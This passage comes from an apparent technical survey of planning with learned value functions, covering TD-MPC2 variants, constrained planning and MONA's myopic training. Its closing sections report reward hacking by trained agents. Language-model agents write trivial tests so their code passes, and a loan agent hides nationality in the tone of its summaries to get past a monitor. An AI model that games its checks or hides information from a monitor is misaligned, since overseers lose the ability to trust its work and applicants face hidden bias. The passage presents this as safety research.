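Using the lowest of ten value estimates in TD-MPC2 raised its scores by 0.02 to 0.11, though the gain on Gym was within the margin of error. TD-MPC2 still scored far below MRS.Q on Gym, so overestimation can't explain the whole difference between them.

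Training ten value networks and running a planner at every step takes about as much computation as TD-MPC2, but much more than MR.Q, which does not use a planner.

### When the learned value is too low

Spieler and Behnke found errors in the opposite direction. On the running dog, TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high early in training but too low by the end. The gap was also smaller than the one Lin and colleagues measured on their tasks.

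They then tested whether value networks recognise good behaviour that they haven't learned from. The good behaviour came from BMPC, a 2025 successor to TD-MPC2 whose policy network learns to imitate the planner. On this task BMPC's policy network scores 670, while TD-MPC2's scores 89. Spieler and Behnke evaluated BMPC's episodes with value networks from two versions of TD-MPC2:

- The version trained without a planner put the values much too low and gave nearly the same value to every episode. Its estimates had been fairly accurate for its own, much worse behaviour.
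- The version trained with the planner also put the values too low, but by much less. It was quite accurate for the less successful episodes.

A value network that assigns similar values to all outcomes makes a planner nearly as short-sighted as one that uses only rewards. Search during training partly corrects this because the planner tries better actions than the policy network would, and the value network learns from their results. But the same search causes actor divergence, a mismatch between the planner that collects the data and the policy network whose value is being estimated. Collecting data without the planner would remove this mismatch but produce worse data.

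The study shows that always lowering the estimates is not a safe default, because a penalty increases the error when V̂ already undervalues good actions. It covers one robot and one task, with three training runs, so it doesn't show that underestimation is common.

Spieler and Behnke tested a penalty that lowers a plan's score when TD-MPC2's five value networks give widely different estimates. They applied it only after training, and the results were mixed. TD-MPC2's average score fell from 657 to 652 on eight DeepMind Control tasks, and its success rate fell from 67% to 62% on eight object-handling tasks. On eight humanoid tasks, its average score fell from 761 to 166, but nearly all of that drop came from one task, reaching for a point in space, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The same penalty left BMPC's score on the Control tasks unchanged and improved its results on several humanoid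 tasks, such as running.

### Keeping plans close to the policy

The remedies differ in what they change. LOOP changes the planner, with a method called actor regularized control (ARC). The planner looks for a high score but limits how far its distribution over plans may move from the policy network's distribution. The solution gives each plan a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{network}}(\text{plan}) \times e^{\,\text{score}/\eta},$$

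where a larger η keeps the planner closer to the network. Suppose the network gives plan A a probability of 99% and plan B 1%. The plans are equally good, but the value network overrates B by 2.5. A planner that takes the highest score always chooses B. With η = 1, ARC raises B's probability only to about 11%.

Even if plan B really were better by 2.5, ARC would give it the same 11%. Lin and colleagues object that this restriction hurts exploration, and point out that LOOP doesn't match TD-MPC, which has no such restriction. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of ARC alone.

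Dream-MPC stays close to the policy in a different way, by taking only five plans from the policy network and improving each with one step of gradient ascent on the predicted score. This takes 15 model predictions per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's planner. The table shows average scores on the eight Control tasks when Spieler and Behnke used the different planners with already trained networks.

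| Trained networks | Policy network alone | Dream-MPC's planner | TD-MPC2's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 367 | 433 | 657 |
| BMPC | 706 | 725 | 711 |

With TD-MPC2's weak policy network, staying close to the network's actions lost most of the benefit of planning. With BMPC's strong network, Dream-MPC's planner did slightly better than the wider search, but neither planner improved much on the network alone. On the eight object-handling tasks, BMPC's policy network alone succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 79% for Dream-MPC's planner and 58% for the wider search.

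Restricting the planner's choice of actions matters most when the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try out an overrated action. Hu and Xu tested such a restriction with VPFlow. Its policy is a generative model, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called noise, into a short sequence of actions resembling those in the dataset. A planner can therefore search for good noise instead of good actions, and the policy network converts any noise it tries into actions that the recorded robots might have taken.

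The VPFlow paper compared four versions that used the same trained networks. Two used the cross-entropy method, one on raw actions and the other on noise. VPFlow's own search keeps several good noise lists, tries random changes to each, and replaces a list only if a change raises the predicted score.

| Search | Moving around, 12 datasets | Handling objects, 18 datasets | All 30 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
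| None, policy alone | 57.5% | 8.3% | 28.0% |
| Cross-entropy method on actions | 22.6% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Cross-entropy method on noise | 53.2% | 31.5% | 40.2% |
| VPFlow's search on noise | 72.2% | 38.7% | 52.1% |

The difference between 10.0% and 40.2% is the most informative because only the search space changed. Hu and Xu attribute the failure with raw actions to plans that exploit the score by leaving the range of the data. Their explanation is plausible, but searching raw actions also takes the planner outside the range where its model is reliable, and the experiment doesn't separate value error from model error. The search method also mattered, since the cross-entropy method on noise did slightly worse than no search on the movement tasks.

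### Moving the policy towards the planner

Designers can also leave the planner unconstrained and train the policy network to act more like it. The value network then learns the value of behaviour closer to the agent's own, and its training targets include fewer actions that the agent has never tried.

TD-M(PC)² does this with a small change to TD-MPC2. The agent saves the planner's final distribution μ along with each recorded action. The policy network learns to propose actions that, on average, score as high as possible on

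$$\hat Q(s,a) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid s) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where π is the policy network's own distribution. The term with α rewards varied actions, and the term with β rewards actions that the planner considered likely. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation. It cut the overestimation on all four tasks where Lin and colleagues had measured it. On 14 tasks with the 61-control humanoid, the average score at the end of training was more than double TD-MPC2's. On seven simpler but still demanding tasks, the gain was slight.

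Lin and colleagues also tried a version whose policy network only copied the planner and did not use Q. It did nearly as well as the full method on the two tasks they tested. This suggests that much of the gain comes from keeping the network near actions the agent has tried.

The planner improves during training, so a policy network that imitates its stored actions is partly copying an older, worse planner. BMPC therefore reruns the planner on a few recorded states and replaces their old action distributions with new ones. By default, it does this for a batch of 20 every ten training updates.

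Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient TDMPC* that replanning accounts for most of the training time. They also point out that the agent never carries out the newly planned actions, so if the new plans exploit errors in the networks, the policy network learns to do the same and no new data correct it. Chang and colleagues found that the planner's choices changed much more during training than the policy network's, and they suspect that imitating the planner can make training less stable.

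Even with imitation, the value estimates can remain poor. *DPMPC* measured the average size of the value error as a percentage of the planner's return on a running task for a humanoid with 61 controls. BMPC's error was 82% after 0.4 million steps, 55% after 1.2 million and 76% after 2 million. The error of BOOM, which combines imitation with maximising the value, fell from 69% to 59% and then to 29%.

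*DPMPC* attributes the remaining error to the shape of the policy network's distribution. A planner may steer left around an obstacle in one search and right in the next. BMPC and BOOM describe the network's actions with a single Gaussian, which has one peak, so the most likely action may be to go straight ahead. *DPMPC* instead uses a diffusion model, a generative model that can represent several peaks, and trains it on several stored plans for each state. It reports more accurate values than systems with Gaussian policies and the best average performance on 14 tasks. But BOOM's improvement to 29% came with a Gaussian, so the distribution's shape can't explain all of the remaining error. The measurement also doesn't separate actor divergence from ordinary estimation error.

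### Spreading the score over several estimates

A planner can also make each plan's score depend less on any single estimate. *Efficient TDMPC* (May 2026) presents EfficientTDMPC, a system that builds on BMPC and averages in two ways.

It averages over depth. A standard planner with a six-step window adds the value estimate only after step six. EfficientTDMPC calculates the score as if the plan had stopped after one step, two steps and so on up to six, and averages the results:

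$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h=1}^{6} \left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^h \hat V(s_h) \right]$$

Suppose one plan scores 40 at depths one to five and 46 at depth six, because its last state has an inflated value. Another plan scores 42 at every depth. A standard planner compares the scores at depth six and picks the first plan. EfficientTDMPC compares the averages, 41 and 42, and picks the second. But the jump to 46 could be real. The score at depth h assumes that the policy network takes over after h steps, so averaging penalises a plan whose benefit appears only if the agent carries it through to the end.

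EfficientTDMPC also averages over models. It trains four dynamics networks and simulates each plan in all of them. The reward and value networks learn to predict correctly from the simulated states of all four, even when those states are slightly wrong. Evers and colleagues tested this part alone by adding it to BMPC on five tasks and measuring the area under the learning curve, which is higher for agents that learn faster or reach higher scores.

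| Dynamics networks | Gain over BMPC with a single network |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 8 | 33% |

Eight networks did best, but Evers and colleagues used four to limit training time. The complete system reached BMPC's final average performance on 42 tasks with 57% fewer steps of experience. Some of this reduction came from a longer window and from adding new data to training immediately instead of after each episode. Training took 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions, close to BMPC's 45, because Evers and colleagues cut the number of plans in each replanning search to an eighth.

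PL-MPC, the system in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (September 2026), builds on TD-M(PC)² and lowers a plan's terminal value when the value networks give different estimates of it. It subtracts a fraction of the estimates' standard deviation, and that fraction rises from 0 towards 0.5 as the spread grows relative to recent plans. For example, if the estimate is 42, the standard deviation is 4, and the spread is typical of recent plans, the fraction is 0.25 and the planner uses 41.

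PL-MPC's largest gains over TD-M(PC)² came on two difficult humanoid tasks. The average score rose from 98 to 387 on a moving balance board and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles course. Scores on these two tasks varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 255 and 200. PL-MPC scored lower than TD-M(PC)² on five of the 13 humanoid tasks. Removing only the penalty reduced the balance board score from 387 to 206, and removing the longer training targets reduced it to 186.

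The paper also reports a test of both systems on a real robot arm that had to place a wrench over a nut. With the nut size used in training, PL-MPC succeeded in 74% of 31 trials, compared with 61% for TD-M(PC)². That difference of four successes is too small to show that PL-MPC is better.

The spread among value networks' estimates is an imperfect guide to the size of their error. Spieler and Behnke tested this on the running dog with BMPC's planner and five value networks. Episodes with a larger spread had much lower returns (rank correlation −0.88), but the spread correlated less strongly with the actual value error (0.68).

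EfficientTDMPC uses a similar penalty only when it replans old states to train the policy network, not when it acts. The agent can therefore still try uncertain actions and learn from them, while the policy network avoids copying them. On eight tasks, Evers and colleagues found that the penalty helped only where an episode could end early, for example because the humanoid fell. A likely reason is that an overrated plan that ends the episode loses all later reward, while in other tasks the agent can recover. They therefore use the penalty only for tasks where episodes can end early, and haven't tested that rule on other benchmarks.

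## Changing goals, constraints and deliberately short horizons

Penalties and ensembles can make a value estimate more accurate, but only for the reward function the agent trained on. If the designer changes the reward, even an exact V\* becomes wrong, and a planner that keeps using it may steer toward the wrong states.

### A value that leads to the old goal

An agent stands in room 5 of a passage of eleven rooms, numbered 0 to 10. It can step left, step right or stay. Entering room 10 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The agent has learned the exact values for this task, which fall by a factor of 0.9 per room, from 10 in room 9 to 4.78 in room 2. The designer then moves the reward to room 0 and gives the planner the new reward function. The learned model needs no change, because the agent's actions still move it in the same way.

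| Planner | Best score going left | Best score going right | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old values, H = 3 | 3.49 | 6.56 | Right |
| Reward only, H = 3 | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| Old values, H = 5 | 6.56 | 5.90 | Left |
| Reward only, H = 5 | 6.56 | 0 | Left |
| New values, H = 1 | 6.56 | 5.31 | Left |

With a three-step window, neither direction leads to a reward, so the old terminal values determine the plan and the agent walks to room 9. It then stays around there, because no three-step plan ends in a room with a higher old value. The reward-only planner has no bias towards the old goal, but its window is still too short to give it a basis for choosing a direction. With a five-step window, the actual reward is within range and both planners find it.

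If the agent keeps learning, new experience corrects the old values, but slowly. The first step spent in room 9 gives a TD target of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the value drops from 10 to 9.5. Because each target is computed from the outdated value, halving that value takes 14 updates.

To reuse a model with a new reward, the designer must be able to compute that reward from the model's predictions. This is easy when the model predicts positions and the reward depends on them. It is harder with TD-MPC2, whose reward network has learned the old reward and whose latent state was shaped partly by the old rewards and values. A value-equivalent model may have discarded a distinction that the new task needs. The training data must also cover the part of the environment where the new goal lies.

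Maes and colleagues built a software platform that separates the model from the goal, so changing the goal requires only a new target observation. They note that researchers usually test such models under conditions close to the training data, where a model can succeed by using correlations that hold nowhere else. Their platform therefore lets testers change colours, shapes, masses and friction within the same task.

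### One value function for many goals

A goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) also takes the goal as an input, and estimates the return from state s when the task is to reach g. In the passage, the exact function is 10 × 0.9^(d−1), where d is the number of rooms between the agent and the goal. If the prize moves, g changes from 10 to 0 and the function needs no retraining.

In the 2026 system VPFlow, a single value network of this kind guides a planner well on robot tasks. But the network has to generalise to goals that are rarely or never reached in its recordings. The format also limits the tasks, since it can express "reach the door" but not "reach the door, but stay off the wet floor".

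Successor features are another partial answer. They require the designer to write the reward as a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w, where φ is a list of measurements for each step and w holds their weights. The agent then learns the expected discounted sum of each feature under a policy π:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_t\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

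The second equation follows from the first because the weights don't change over time and can be moved outside the sum. A new task with the same features needs only a new w.

Suppose the passage has two features, one for arriving in room 10 and one for arriving in room 0. From room 5, the policy "always walk right" has successor features (0.656, 0), and "always walk left" has (0, 0.656). The old weights (10, 0) give the two policies values of 6.56 and 0. The new weights (0, 10) swap these values, and an agent that has stored both policies can switch to walking left immediately.

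An agent that has learned only "always walk right" gains much less. Its successor features correctly predict that this policy will never reach room 0, so the new value of every action is 0, except for stepping left from room 1. The features can be reused with the new reward, but they still describe the old policy. They also can't represent a reward for anything that φ leaves out.

### Constraints that a single number hides

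A value also doesn't show which rewards and penalties produced the return. If the reward includes a collision penalty, an agent that earns 50 and loses 10 for a collision has the same return as an agent that earns 40 and hits nothing. A planner that compares terminal values can't distinguish these outcomes, and changing the penalty makes the values outdated.

Within its planning horizon, a planner predicts every step, so it can check each plan against an explicit limit. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which includes a cost function c(s, a) alongside the reward. The agent must maximise its return while keeping its expected discounted cost at or below a threshold d₀. A planner can apply a new limit at its next decision without retraining, as long as it can predict the relevant cost.

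Sikchi and colleagues added such a check to LOOP and called the result safeLOOP. It trains five dynamics models from different random starting weights, simulates every candidate plan in all of them, and judges the plan by the worst prediction:

$$\max_{k=1,\dots,5}\ \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, c\big(s^{(k)}_t, a_t\big) \;\le\; d_0,$$

where s^(k) is the state that model k predicts. If four models predict that a car will miss an obstacle and the fifth predicts a collision with a cost of 1, the average cost is 0.2 but the worst case is 1. A plan on which the models disagree therefore has to be safe in all five.

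When enough candidates meet the limit, the planner refits its distribution to only those candidates, weighted by the usual value-based score. When too few do, it ignores reward for that round and refits to the candidates with the lowest cost, so an agent that is already in danger first tries to get out of it.

Sikchi and colleagues tested safeLOOP with an eight-step window on two Safety Gym tasks, where a simulated point or car must reach a goal without touching obstacles. It earned more reward than three model-free safety methods (CPO, LBPO and PPO-Lagrangian) and learned from far less experience. Its average cost per episode fell below 10, while the official benchmark's limit is 25. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because safeLOOP limits cost only inside its window and the other methods limit it over the whole future. To account for this, Sikchi and colleagues set the other methods'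 threshold to safeLOOP's final cost.

On the simulated drifting car, the constraint was to stay inside a 1.2-metre circle. SafeLOOP achieved higher reward than safePETS, the constrained planner without a terminal value. According to the paper's text, safeLOOP also had the fewest violations during training, but a caption describes its safety only as competitive.

### After the window ends

SafeLOOP aimed for zero cost in every window but still incurred some. Its five models learn from the same data, so they can all miss the same obstacle. SafeLOOP can also enter a state from which a collision is unavoidable but still more than eight steps away, like the car that was too close to the wall to brake.

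The terminal value does not account for costs beyond the window, because safeLOOP learns it from rewards, and the cost is a separate signal. Suppose two plans have zero cost inside the window. If one scores 50 but ends at high speed, heading for an obstacle, and the other scores 45 and ends at a safe speed, safeLOOP picks the first.

A designer could train a second value function, V̂_c, to predict the cost after the window, and require

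$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^H \hat V_c(s_H) \le d_0.$$

This keeps cost separate from reward, but V̂_c has errors too. A planner searching for high reward among plans that pass this test tends to find states whose future cost V̂_c underestimates. A terminal safe set avoids that problem if the designer can construct one, which is much easier for a braking car than for a robot in a crowded kitchen.

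### When foresight is the problem

In all of these cases, the designer wants the agent to look further ahead, which assumes the reward measures what the designer wants. If it doesn't, an agent that looks further ahead has more ways to collect reward without doing the intended task, a problem called reward hacking.

The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that need only one action from multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps that are not enough on their own. For example, in the paper's Camera Dropbox gridworld, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it records a box going in, so the intended behaviour earns slightly less than 1. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put two boxes in the hole and earn nearly 2.

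Blocking the camera earns no reward by itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value function carries the second box's reward back to this earlier step, just as the reward in the chain from A to D spread back to A. An agent with more accurate values therefore blocks the camera more reliably.

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts this link. It trains the agent to choose, at each step, the action that maximises

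$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is for the future. The sum has the same form as a one-step planner's score, r + γV̂(s′), with approval in place of the discounted value. Approval is thus a form of reward shaping, but the overseer must predict the future and may not wait to observe the results.

Two theorems in the paper cover cases where approval equals a value function. If approval equals the expected value of the next state under the best policy, the formula becomes the Bellman equation and MONA finds the best policy. If approval equals the expected value of the next state under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it performs one step of policy improvement on the expert's policy.

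### What MONA did in its test environments

Two of the three environments use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and have two steps. In the first of these environments, the agent writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code that must pass them. A second model rewards tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. For example, if the function should check whether a triangle has two equal sides, a one-line program that always returns "True" would pass ten correct tests whose answers are all "True".

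Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA, and changed only whether the reward for the code also influenced how the agent wrote tests. The agent given ordinary training learned to write trivial tests. It earned a higher observed reward than the MONA agent, whose programs did better on hidden, high-quality tests. The starting point was artificial, since the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

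The second environment concerns loans. The agent rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then makes a decision from its own rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow does so 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Swapping the nationality on otherwise identical applications sharply reduced its score. The swap made no difference to the agent trained with MONA, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

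In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to produce collusion, with the agents taking turns to win for a penny. The agents occasionally tried this but settled on honest bidding, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this result to problems with the training setup.

### How long a horizon is safe

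Camera Dropbox allows a longer optimisation horizon, so the agent maximises several steps of reward plus approval at the end. This is the value-based score again, with the overseer's approval as the terminal term. For illustration, suppose the intended route takes 4 steps, and a hacking agent gets its first box in at step 8 and its second at step 12. The approval comes from an expert who would never push in a second box.

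| Horizon | Reward only | Reward plus approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 steps | No preference | Intended route |
| 4 to 11 steps | Intended route (0.96) | Intended route |
| 12 steps or more | Hack (1.88) | Hack |

Approval lets the agent do the task at short horizons, but it doesn't prevent the hack once both boxes fall inside the horizon. In the real gridworld, the horizon at which the agent began to hack depended on its starting position. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, which narrowed the safe range by raising its lower end. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, who worked on MONA, said a range of roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked with noisy approval.

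The horizon here is the training horizon, the number of steps over which later rewards can influence what the agent learns to do now. It differs from the planning window, which is the number of steps a planner simulates before it acts. A planner with a one-step window would still block the camera if it used values learned from the flawed reward, because those values already include the reward for the second box. A short window limits foresight only if the terminal term doesn't account for later rewards.

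An agent trained one step at a time can still act as if it plans far ahead, just as language models trained to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs. MONA removes the reward for learning a multi-step hack, but the agent could still get such a plan from another source.

### What the overseer may know

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms its approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish the task and using the reward it earned as the approval. The agent again learned to encode nationality, this time to steer the frozen copy. Approval based on results brings back the incentive MONA was meant to remove, and an ordinary learned value function is based on results.

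Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a harder case in the interview. Suppose an AI system designing chemicals happens on one that is mildly intoxicating. The overseer imagines trying it, predicts feeling pleased with the result, and approves. Training then favours more intoxicating chemicals, one approved step at a time. Lindner had no answer to this, but thought it unlikely that an overseer would predict the good rating without also noticing the bad reason for it. Filan's point is that overseers are vulnerable to this failure when they can predict outcomes without understanding their causes, but not when they predict nothing or understand everything.

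MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. On the coding task, an agent could write a program that lists the expected test answers. The agent can also still try to impress the overseer with its current action.

### The price in performance

An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss good strategies that the overseer can't. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. They write that MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because top players who saw the move took it seriously quite quickly. Lindner expects MONA to reach well beyond human level because judging a strategy is easier than finding it. He often recognises a good research proposal that he would not have thought of.

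Filan suggested measuring how much performance is lost under MONA by training a Go program with it, using a strong amateur's value function as the approval, and seeing how far the program could surpass the amateur. The theorem about experts guarantees only that the program would play no worse than the amateur. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually still detect and correct.

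Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied MONA with learned approval. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, a neural-network agent given ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%, while one trained using MONA with exact approval never hacked and succeeded in 99.9%. Heath replaced the exact approval with two small classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other that of hacking, and used the difference between the two estimates as the reward.

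The best of these agents never hacked either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings were run only once. The agent may have avoided hacking only because it was too weak to do it, so the result does not establish that learned approval is safe. Longer training could improve the agent or bring the hack back.

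Limiting the horizon also leaves the flawed reward in place. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that training language-model agents directly on a proxy reward reliably raised that reward but did not improve hidden safety performance, and sometimes lowered it. The paper suggests that better exploration and better assignment of credit to earlier actions may not be enough to fix this. MONA instead withholds credit for later rewards, so its safety depends on the quality of the immediate reward and the approval.
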